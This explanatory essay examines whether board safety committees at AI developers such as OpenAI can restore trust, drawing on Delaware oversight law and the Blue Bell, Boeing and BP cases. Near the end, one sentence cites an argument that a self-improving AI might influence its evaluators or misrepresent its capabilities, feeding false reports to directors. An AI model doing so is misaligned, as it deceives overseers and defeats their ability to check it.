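# Board safety committees at AI companies and whether they can restore trust

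## What a board safety committee is for, and why people doubt it

A board safety committee is a small group of a company's directors that the full board has assigned to oversee safety. The main example in the AI industry is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. OpenAI has given the committee authority, "along with the full board", to hold back a new model until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

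That power ought to reassure people who doubt that a company under commercial pressure will stop when it should. But the committee's members sit on the same board that hires the chief executive, and that board has its own ties to management and investors. Companies in aviation, oil, mining and social media set up similar committees before AI companies did, so there is a record to judge the idea by.

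### Boards, committees and what directors owe

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, as are OpenAI's business and its rival Anthropic. The state's *General Corporation Law* places a company's affairs under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Most directors of a large company do not work there, and the board meets several times a year. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and large transactions, and oversees the executives who run the company day to day.

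Delaware law allows a board to delegate almost all of its authority to a committee of its own members, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a law school text, explains. A board could therefore give a safety committee the final word on whether a product goes on sale, but it doesn't have to. The board sets the committee's task in a resolution or charter, and that task may be to decide, to recommend, or only to listen to briefings. As a result, two committees with the same name can have very different powers.

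In *The Delaware Way* (Delaware Corporate Law), the state of Delaware sets out two main duties of directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and courts have drawn from it a duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's key risks. Courts generally defer to the business judgment of directors who have acted loyally and carefully. Directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, not to people injured by the company's product, though those people may have other legal claims.

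A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both take this form. The Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not get the highest value for stockholders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). So directors of an AI company that is a PBC may give up some profit for safety without breaching their duty to investors.

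That is a permission, and outsiders get little from it. Under the same part of the Delaware Code, the public benefit provisions create no duty to the people who stand to benefit. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's introduction, notes that a Delaware PBC has to report on its social goals only to its stockholders, and only once every two years.

Much of the case for a safety committee depends on its directors being independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no tie that could sway their judgment. American stock exchanges list some ties that disqualify a director, such as recent employment at the company or large payments from it. For any other tie, the company's own board decides whether it compromises one of its members. A company whose shares are not traded on an exchange does not have to follow these rules, and can use its own definition of independence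 unless a regulator or an investor has negotiated a stricter one.

The formal tests mostly cover jobs and money, which are easy to check, and often miss friendship or admiration for a founder. They can also make someone look less independent than they are. Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation has appointed to the SSC, led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a nonprofit research group and worked on model testing for the US government. Observers could count his old job as a tie to OpenAI or as the reason he will know which questions to ask.

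Controlled companies, which are listed companies where one shareholder or group has more than half the votes for directors, raise a harder problem. Stock exchanges exempt them from some independence rules, including the rule that most directors be independent, but still require an independent audit committee. A founder with a minority of the equity can control a company by holding shares that carry extra votes, and can then decide how long each director stays on the board.

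### The argument for a committee

The simplest argument for a safety committee is that a full board has too little time to assess AI models properly. The board must cover accounts, strategy, executive pay, acquisitions and lawsuits in a handful of meetings. Judging whether a new model is safe to release means reading long technical evaluations and knowing enough to see what they leave out. Three or four directors can do that reading, and the board can choose them for their expertise. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Another member, the retired general Paul Nakasone, once commanded US Cyber Command (Fortune, 2025).

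A committee also gives bad news a fixed route to the board. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal that borrows from older industries, describes how unwelcome facts otherwise drop out on the way up, because managers at each level gain by reporting success. Senior management then sees only a small part of what it needs. If the head of safety reports to a committee in person every month, the news passes through fewer people. And because safety is already on the agenda, nobody has to decide that a worry is serious enough to disturb the board.

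Meetings also produce minutes and briefing documents, which show what the directors knew and when. An executive who has put a warning in writing can point to it later, and a director who received it cannot claim not to have known about it. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore warnings about key risks, so these records may change how people behave long before anyone reads them in court.

At AI companies, what matters most is who decides whether to go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that most leave the chief executive wide discretion over that decision. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains why such decisions are hard to make honestly. Several companies have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities,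 but a pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. A chief executive who has promised growth to investors feels this pressure more than most. A director who did not build the model, and whose standing does not depend on the launch date, is better placed to refuse.

### The audit committee as a model

Advocates can point to a law based on this reasoning. Enron and WorldCom, two large American companies, collapsed in accounting frauds in 2001 and 2002. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required listed companies to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. The committee hires, pays and oversees the company's outside auditor. It must have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees, and it can hire its own lawyers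 and advisers at the company's expense.

Each of these provisions takes something out of management's control. The Act gave the committee the power to dismiss the auditor. An executive with that power could influence the auditor's opinion. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* treats audit committees as the usual way for a board to oversee risk and argues that AI developers need the same kind of oversight.

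Schuett focuses on a less familiar part of the arrangement, internal audit. This team works inside the company but reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, rather than to senior management. It tests whether the company's controls work. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can rely on that assessment. At an AI developer, internal auditors could examine how the company chooses which dangerous capabilities to test for, or sit in on the meetings where staff argue over results. They could also take reports from whistleblowers who do not trust their own managers.

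The comparison with audit committees can teach a company a lot about designing a safety committee, but it is less useful for predicting whether the committee will work. An audit committee is part of a larger system that includes accounting standards developed over decades, an outside auditor whom the law requires and whose opinion anyone can read, and a securities regulator behind the auditor. If the accounts turn out to be false, the company may have to restate them in public.

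A safety committee at an AI company has far fewer established standards to apply than an audit committee, which can ask whether the accounts follow the accounting standard. When Schuett wrote, the field had not yet settled on best practices for evaluating models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* pointed out that aviation and nuclear power have defined levels of acceptable risk, while AI developers set theirs implicitly, through whatever precautions they choose. Directors who have to ask whether a model is safe enough may therefore find that management's definition of "safe enough" is the only one available.

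### The argument against

The board that created the committee can rewrite its charter, replace its members or dissolve it. *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, a company-formation firm's guide, notes that a full board can overrule its executive committee, and the same is true of a safety committee unless a binding document protects it. A refusal by the committee therefore stands only as long as most of the board tolerates it. This matters most when a delay would cost the company a lot of money or let a competitor get ahead, which is when a safety committee is most needed.

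Management also strongly influences what the committee sees. By OpenAI's own description, company leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the people whose decision is under review prepare the evidence. Schuett treats this as a general weakness of boards, because outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they would like to hear. The review can fail even if nobody lies, for example if executives choose which tests to run or send two hundred pages the night before the meeting. Schuett adds that the people who build a model often evaluate it as well, so the results can be filtered before they reach any executive. He proposes internal audit as a remedy, but acknowledges that senior management can capture the auditors and that auditors find only the faults they have the skill to recognise.

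Part-time service is another problem, because a director who also runs a university department or another company may have only a few days a month to give. A car or an aircraft stays roughly the same after certification, but some dangerous capabilities of AI models are discovered only after release, sometimes long after, as Schuett describes. A committee that meets to approve a launch is therefore reviewing the model when people know least about it.

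People also doubt these committees because of the directors' ties. People who sit on technology boards often run or invest in companies that do business with one another. Even directors with no money at stake owe their seats to a founder, a group of investors or the colleagues who nominated them, and those who hope to stay have a reason to keep these people happy. Their deference can look like a reasonable decision not to fight over a particular launch, rather than corruption.

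Finally, a company may set up a committee because it costs little and looks responsible. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that risk management can turn "purely performative" when no independent group checks it regularly, and there is no reason to think committees are exempt. Outsiders have great trouble telling a working committee from one that exists for show. If a committee has never stopped a release, every model may have been ready when it reached the committee, or the members may approve whatever comes before them. In November 2025 Fortune quoted Kolter as saying that the SSC could request delays until the company had put certain protections in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, saying that its proceedings are confidential.

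Committees have decent reasons for that confidentiality, since directors argue more freely in private and a safety review may contain details that would help an attacker. Defenders of committees can also say that most of the benefit comes before any vote, because executives who expect hard questions will fix problems first. They may well be right, but in that case a lack of vetoes isn't evidence for or against a committee, and people who distrusted the company at the start still have no reason to change their minds.

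### Whose trust, and what each group can see

Many Americans distrust AI companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Neither poll asked about board committees, but the 86% figure is awkward for a company that offers one, because respondents favoured independent standards and a committee of directors is part of the company. In the Pew survey, 67% also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate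 AI effectively.

The public sees less of a committee's work than the other groups whose trust is in question. It learns about the committee from company announcements, journalists, and sometimes an accident. Many people an AI system could harm will never have bought anything from the company that made it.

Employees see the most of a safety committee's effects. They know which warnings they raised, whether a launch date moved afterwards, and what happened to the colleague who objected. They seldom see the committee's minutes, but they can judge it by these effects, and they share what they know with one another.

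How much regulators can see depends on whether a law or an agreement entitles them to documents. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and obtained commitments about its governance, which the OpenAI Foundation now cites as part of the Safety and Security Committee's standing. They had this unusual access because OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities.

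A large investor may have a seat on the board or be able to call someone who does, while a small one reads the filings. Stockholders in a Delaware company can ask to inspect certain company records and can sue on the company's behalf. Investors have an interest in safety because they lose money if a disaster ruins the company, but they do not bear the harm to everyone else. A committee could therefore satisfy them completely and still be too lax to protect the public.

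Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, can put questions into a contract and run their own tests, while someone who uses a chatbot at home can do neither. Both get the model after the company has decided to release it, so they can judge the product but have to guess how the company made that decision.

A committee can therefore earn trust from some of these people and none from others. If its objections delay a launch by three weeks, an engineer at the company can see that it has influence, but a newspaper reader may never hear about the delay.

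### How organisations win trust back

Research on damaged trust helps explain what a committee could contribute. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) proposes an account of how organisations recover after a scandal, accident or other failure that calls their legitimacy into question. It divides trustworthiness into three parts: ability, benevolence (real concern for the people affected) and integrity. An organisation can fail in one and keep the others, although experiments suggest that damage in one tends to spread.

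In their account, repairing trust takes two kinds of action. The first, which they call distrust regulation, constrains people in the organisation from misbehaving again. It includes new rules, monitoring, penalties, changes to who may decide what, and the removal of incentives that encouraged the misconduct. The second, trustworthiness demonstration, requires the organisation to show good faith and competence through what it does, for instance by admitting responsibility, making amends and repeatedly meeting its new commitments. Constraint alone is not enough, because people can stop expecting a company to do harm without starting to expect it to do well.

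A safety committee mainly constrains executives, for example by stopping them from releasing a model too early. It can also give the public evidence that the company is trustworthy, but only if people can see the committee at work. A committee that keeps its proceedings secret loses most of that benefit.

Gillespie and Dietz add that controls seem to restore more trust when an organisation adopts them voluntarily. If a regulator imposes them, people may put compliance down to fear of punishment and expect the organisation to look for a way round them. AI companies that volunteer for oversight should gain from this, but a board can usually take back what it has volunteered, and people who are already suspicious will think of that. The most persuasive commitment would seem to be a voluntary one that the company cannot easily undo.

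After a failure, people are watchful and give more weight to bad signs than to good ones, especially when judging integrity. The signals from different parts of the organisation therefore have to agree. A code of ethics does little if managers still reward staff only for hitting targets. Similarly, even a safety committee with distinguished members will not persuade employees who see the company dismiss people for raising safety concerns.

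The evidence for this theory has limits. The article deals with employees' trust in their employer, but much of the research it draws on comes from experiments on trust between two individuals. According to the article, those findings transfer poorly to organisations. *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, a later case study by Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, examines how a British utility company tried to regain the trust of its stakeholders more widely after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. It discusses the merits of open investigations, accurate explanations, apologies, penance and reform of the whole system. A new committee would be part of such a reform.

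### Five questions to ask of any committee

Most objections to safety committees are about details that a company can get right or wrong. These details can be identified by asking five questions, which apply equally well to an oil company and an AI developer.

1. Who appoints and removes the members? If the chief executive, a founder or a group of investors can replace a director who says no, the others will know it. Removal deserves as much attention as appointment, and companies tend to publicise it less.

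2. What ties do the members have? Money and past employment count, and so do friendships and shared business interests. It also matters whether anyone other than the board has examined them.

3. What information reaches the members without management's filter? Safety staff might report to them directly, or internal auditors might. They might have the budget to hire experts of their own. A committee that receives only management's slides can be no better informed than management wants it to be.

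4. What can they stop? Some committees can block a release themselves, while others can only ask the full board to do so. The power may cover public launches and leave out training, or the use of a model inside the company. And someone else may be able to reverse the decision.

5. What can outsiders check? A published charter shows what the committee may do. It takes more than that to show what the committee has done: a count of the releases it delayed, say, or a report by an assessor whom the company cannot edit.

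## Blue Bell and Boeing: when courts began to expect boards to monitor safety

Until the 1990s, Delaware law gave directors little reason to look for trouble inside their companies. The state's Supreme Court had held in 1963 that a board could rely on its employees' honesty until something made it suspicious, so a director who heard of no problems was usually not liable. The duty to monitor key risks, known as the oversight duty, dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company.

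### The Caremark duty

Government investigators had spent four years examining whether Caremark's employees broke federal and state health care laws. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and the two sides settled. William Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, had only to decide whether the terms were fair. He approved them, although he thought the claims were weak. In his opinion, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), he also explained that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system good enough to bring serious problems to the board in time. As part of the settlement, Caremark set up a compliance and ethics committee of its board.

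The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning in 2006 in *Stone v. Ritter* and described two ways directors can breach the duty. They can fail completely to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to watch over it, for instance by ignoring the warnings it produces. Either way they have acted in bad faith, which the court treats as disloyalty to the company. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but no company can excuse disloyalty. A director who breaches the oversight duty may therefore have to pay personally, and a shareholder who alleges a breach has to prove bad faith rather than carelessness.

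Few shareholders succeed with this claim, which Allen himself called "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Because the claim belongs to the company, the board would normally decide whether to pursue it. To sue anyway, a shareholder must give specific reasons to doubt that most of the directors could decide impartially, and must do so before getting the right to question witnesses or demand internal emails.

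The claim usually fails, too, if the board had any real system in place. A Delaware court dismissed one against the directors of General Motors after defects in its cars had killed and injured customers. GM had a procedure for reporting risks to the board, and the shareholders were essentially arguing that it should have had a better one. In July 2025, almost thirty years after Caremark, an oversight claim involving a director of a public company went to trial, perhaps for the first time, according to a September 2026 post by Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

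### Blue Bell's ice cream

The case that tied the duty to product safety concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker that the Kruse family had run since 1919. In early 2015, five adults in Kansas and three in Texas caught listeria, a bacterial infection, from its products, and three of the Kansas patients died. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders.

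One of those shareholders inspected the company's records and then sued. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) set out the allegations that the complaint drew from those records. The Delaware Supreme Court had to assume that the allegations were true because it was deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

Management had plenty of warning. From 2009, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found problems at Blue Bell's three plants, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons and a spider's web near the ingredients. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The chief executive, Paul Kruse, received some of the inspectors' reports.

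Almost none of this appears in the board's minutes. The directors met in January 2014, days after an outside laboratory had twice reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant, but the minutes contain nothing about those reports. The April minutes record a brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from the state's environmental regulator. In September an executive told the board that a recent sanitation audit "went well", and that was the only mention of food safety before the recalls began. The board met again on February 19, 2015, after Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell's products, and still did not discuss the contamination. The company began its first recall four days later. In late March, with people ill and the recall growing, the directors passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff.

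The lower court had dismissed the case. It reasoned that Blue Bell had a monitoring system, because the company had a sanitation manual, paid outside auditors and gave the board regular reports about operations. In that court's view, the shareholder was only complaining that the system had worked badly. Strine disagreed because the manuals, audits and government inspections informed management, and nothing required management to report the findings to the board. He wrote that food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company that made one product, and that its directors had made no effort to learn about it.

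Strine listed what the board lacked, starting with a food safety committee. It also had no regular process for management to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. He explained that shareholders who bring such claims usually lose because they have to concede that the board had some form of oversight, such as a relevant committee, a reporting protocol or outside monitors. Blue Bell's directors could point to none of these, only to managers who talked about operations when they chose to.

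The court did not require food companies to have a food-safety committee. Boards keep wide discretion to design a monitoring system that suits their business, and regular reports to the full board might have been enough. The judges asked whether the board had tried to monitor food safety, not whether a committee would have prevented the outbreak. The parties settled before any court decided whether Blue Bell's directors had breached their duty.

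In the same opinion, Strine found reason to doubt whether one director, W.J. Rankin, could decide impartially about suing the Kruse family. Rankin had retired as Blue Bell's finance chief by the time of the lawsuit and had once voted against Paul Kruse, but he owed his whole career to the family, who had also led a fundraising campaign to name a college building after him. He had opposed Kruse in February 2016, when the board decided that one person should no longer be both chairman and chief executive. Kruse, who held both jobs, threatened to resign as chief executive, so the directors voted again and all but two of them gave way. A safety committee drawn from that board would have had trouble overruling him.

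### Boeing's board before and between the crashes

*Marchand* came out in June 2019, three months after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had entered service two years earlier with flight-control software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

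Boeing's board oversaw safety much as Blue Bell's had. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a derivative suit led by two public pension funds, from New York State and Colorado, which obtained internal documents before drafting their complaint. According to the complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk. The board didn't regularly schedule time to discuss safety, and management reported on it when it saw fit, usually with good news.

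The directors did not change their approach after the Lion Air crash. They held their first conference call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. They treated the crash largely as a problem of publicity and legal exposure. In February 2019, weeks before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, they considered an internal investigation but decided to wait for the regulators to finish theirs.

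### The Aerospace Safety Committee

In April 2019 the board formed a temporary committee to review how Boeing designed and developed aircraft. After a five-month review, the directors approved a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August to oversee the safe design, manufacture, operation and maintenance of Boeing's products (Boeing, 2019). Its chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines. The other members were Lynn Good, who ran the electricity company Duke Energy, and Lawrence Kellner, a former head of Continental Airlines. All three knew industries where accidents kill people, but they had also been Boeing directors during both crashes, so the board had asked some of the people whose oversight was in question to improve it. John Richardson, another retired admiral, joined the board and the committee that October.

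The board also recommended changes to the information the committee would receive. Boeing created a Product and Services Safety organisation to investigate anonymous concerns and cases of undue pressure on staff, and to report to both senior management and the committee. Engineers across the company would report to the chief engineer instead of the heads of the business units whose deadlines they had to meet.

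In October the directors took the chairmanship from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and gave it to David Calhoun, who said the board had "full confidence" in Muilenburg, according to Boeing. They dismissed Muilenburg in December and replaced him with Calhoun.

Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025), last amended that December, requires every member to be independent, but the full board elects the members each year and can remove any of them at any time. The chief engineer and the chief aerospace safety officer must make sure that each meeting covers significant safety events since the last one, and they and other senior staff can speak to the directors in a private session. Twice a year the committee reviews how the company handles concerns that employees submit through its "Speak Up" portal. The committee can also hire outside experts at Boeing's expense.

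The Boeing committee's power over decisions is much weaker. It reviews, advises and makes recommendations to the board, but its charter gives it no authority to halt a production line or hold back a delivery. OpenAI has promised its Safety and Security Committee more power of this kind.

### The ruling and the settlement

The committee created in 2019 could not protect the directors from a lawsuit over their earlier conduct. On September 7, 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the oversight claim against them. She followed Strine's reasoning closely and found that the complaint supported both forms of the claim: that the board had set up no system for monitoring aircraft safety, and that it had then ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash. Like *Marchand*, the ruling only let the case proceed, and no trial followed.

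Two months later the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million. This was the largest derivative settlement in the Court of Chancery up to then, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that represented the pension funds. It was a little over 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing, which was more than $20 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. The settlement gives future directors little reason to fear that carelessness about safety will cost them much personally.

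The governance terms may have been worth more. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three directors with such a background. It wrote the separation of chairman and chief executive into its bylaws. The chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer would have to report to the safety committee, so the committee would no longer depend on their goodwill for information. Boeing also promised to publish details of its safety programmes.

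Under the settlement, which Zurn approved in February 2022, Boeing would have an ombudsperson for five years to handle employees' safety concerns, including any about interference with the staff who certify aircraft on the government's behalf. The ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, who is part of management. The committee's current charter partly corrects this by giving directors a say in selecting and removing the ombudsperson.

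### What happened on the committee's watch

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as an Alaska Airlines flight climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to make a repair and put it back without the bolts that held it in place.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it documented the removal of parts (NTSB, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025).

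The investigators also concluded that for two years before the accident Boeing's safety management system, its company-wide procedure for finding and dealing with hazards, had been inadequate and had not identified risks in advance, as Airways' *NTSB* reported. It would be unfair to judge the committee by a single aircraft, since directors cannot check bolts, but this finding is harder to excuse. The board had created the committee to oversee manufacturing safety, and the company's own system for it was failing in the committee's third and fourth years. Either the directors did not know, or they knew and could not get it fixed in time.

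Outside experts had meanwhile been studying Boeing below board level. Congress had ordered the review in 2020, and the panel began work in March 2023, ten months before the door plug failed. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, ran or reviewed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. The results appeared in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Under Boeing's ODA, the FAA lets some of the company's employees certify aircraft on its behalf.

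The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else about safety culture. Boeing's written procedures matched international standards, but they were complicated and changed constantly, and many employees did not understand their role in them. Employees questioned whether they could report a problem without retaliation. The panel credited Boeing with reorganising the certification staff in a way that made interference harder, but managers could still punish those employees through their pay or their place in the order of layoffs.

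This is probably the most useful evidence in the Boeing case for anyone designing a safety committee. The 2019 reforms had improved reporting between senior safety officers and directors. Four years later, reporting from lower levels was still unreliable, because a mechanic or engineer who feared retaliation might never report a problem. A committee can meet privately with every senior officer and still not hear about it.

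### Who trusts Boeing again

The FAA has regained some of its trust in Boeing, as it showed by handing back powers it had taken away. In 2019 it took over from Boeing the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and after the door plug failure it capped production at 38 a month. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, and in October, after its own inspectors had reviewed the production lines, it raised the cap to 42. It has also accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and tracks the completion of each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The FAA's confidence therefore rests on restrictions and inspections that it controls. The committee may have helped Boeing pass those inspections, but the FAA did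 not rely on the committee's assurances when it loosened the restrictions.

In response to the panel's report, the Senate Commerce Committee called for safety management systems "with teeth" that existed in reality and not just in name. In 2024 the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to have such systems, which they had until then adopted voluntarily.

Airlines kept ordering Boeing aircraft, but this is weak evidence of trust because the only other large supplier, Airbus, has a waiting list of many years. Employees expressed doubts in the panel's interviews, when the committee was about four years old. Relatives of those who died in the crashes opposed the Justice Department's decision in 2025 to drop its criminal case against Boeing, and they plainly did not think the company's internal reforms had settled the matter. Among investors, the New York comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, welcomed the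 settlement's reforms two years before the door plug blew out, and said he hoped they would help safeguard Boeing and the flying public, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reported.

### AI developers and the limits of the duty

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Lawyers have mostly advised companies that use AI, not those that build it. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) warns that when a company that uses AI handles it badly, its own directors and officers are liable, not the vendor. *AI in the Boardroom*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, says that boards must monitor AI, particularly where it is a mission-critical risk, to use Strine's phrase.

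His reasoning seems to fit AI developers at least as well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI models and products built on them, so the safety of those models is as central to them as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. A board that never discussed model safety would be in serious legal trouble.

But Strine was writing about a company's "central compliance risks", and Blue Bell had detailed food-safety law to comply with. Delaware judges have been much less willing to blame directors for misjudging a business risk. They dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's board after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. A shareholder suing an AI developer would do best to identify a law the company had broken, such as California's 2025 statute requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders to sue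 the directors on its safety committee, so state attorneys general are more likely to hold those directors to their duties.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that an AI system able to improve itself might influence its evaluators, misrepresent its capabilities or change faster than anyone can review it. Directors could then receive false reports even through a proper reporting system.

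The law would probably protect them if they did. Courts punish bad faith under the oversight duty, and a board that has set up a committee, given it a schedule and kept minutes has good evidence that it tried. Shareholders suing Boeing's directors over the door plug could hardly claim that the board had no system for monitoring safety. They would have to show that the directors consciously ignored specific warnings. That has been harder since March 2025, when Delaware largely limited shareholders who inspect a company's records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

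In one case Strine cites, the protection extended to directors at a company where managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee. Shareholders argued that a committee doing its job must have known, but the court dismissed their claim. Directors of an AI company could make the same defence if staff kept alarming test results from the safety committee.

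## BP and Massey Energy: safety committees that were in place before a disaster

Boeing's board set up its safety committee after two crashes. BP, the British oil company, and Massey Energy, an American coal company, already had board safety committees before their worst accidents, and directors at both companies received regular safety reports. Investigators could therefore compare those reports with conditions at the refinery, oil well and mine where the accidents happened.

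### What BP's directors heard before Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. BP formed and paid for an eleven-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The panel's members visited the company's five US refineries, surveyed the workforce and examined reports that managers had sent to the board.

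The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, emphasized the difference between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, and it depends on work such as inspecting equipment and maintaining alarms. BP's injury rate had been improving, and the company took this as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of a major accident.

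The injury rate could not show whether a refinery was at risk of an explosion. Minor injuries are common enough that the rate falls when workers drive more carefully or wear better boots. Explosions are so rare that a refinery can go for years without one while its pipes corrode. The panel noted that BP was not the only company to judge this risk by its injury rate.

BP's Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee was the board committee responsible for safety. From 1999 to 2005, managers gave it an annual report on health, safety, security and the environment, which covered process safety, identified risks to BP's plants and described what managers proposed to do about them. Its members were therefore much better informed than Blue Bell's directors. But the panel found continuing problems in ensuring that managers carried out the company's safety policies.

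Senior managers at BP also received incomplete information. BP combined the figures from its refineries before they reached the head of the refining division, so nobody could pick out one bad refinery. Staff probably under-reported near misses, and the panel found that BP had not built trust between management and the workforce at three of the five refineries, including Texas City. BP relied on its own auditors, who mostly checked that the required procedures existed, and some faults recurred from audit to audit.

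The panel concluded there was a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. It also found that the board had not made sure managers ran an effective system. The panel judged the board against best practice, not the law, and its terms of reference ruled out blaming anyone for the explosion.

One of its ten recommendations was that BP's board employ an independent monitor for at least five years to report to it annually on the company's progress, and that the board itself report publicly. This would give directors a source of information independent of management and give outsiders reports they could check.

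### The committee before Deepwater Horizon

BP promised in January 2007 to implement the panel's recommendations (*BP to act on damning Texas City report*, Process Engineering, 2007). The board hired Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the panel, to advise it on process safety for five years. It gave the committee a larger role in assessing health and safety risks, and the committee became the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. BP also began compiling process safety indicators in the Orange Book, which the committee received every quarter.

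The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that none of BP's independent directors at the time of the Texas City explosion had a professional background in refinery operations and process safety. It asked BP to appoint one who did and put that person on its board's safety committee, but five years after the explosion BP still had no such director. No independent member of the committee had a professional background in offshore drilling either, according to the agency's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

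On April 20, 2010, gas and oil burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. The accident killed 11 people, injured 17 and caused a huge oil spill. BP's shares lost more than 48% of their value in about two months.

The investigators thought the process safety data in the Orange Book were limited. An experienced director might have noticed what was missing and asked for it, but this committee might have had to rely entirely on a BP employee to point out the gaps. Wilson's background was in refining, and the Baker Panel had written its recommendations for five refineries, so operations in the Gulf of Mexico were outside the main expertise of both.

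BP had developed strong procedures for managing major risks after Texas City, but the Macondo well benefited little from them. The company was introducing a new operating management system site by site, and by the end of 2009 it had converted 47 of the 54 sites in its exploration and production division. At Macondo, BP did not carry out its own process for assessing the risk of a major accident. It also did not use its contracts to apply the new system to the hired rig, although the system required it to. A director who asked about the new system's progress could have received an accurate and encouraging answer without learning anything about the well.

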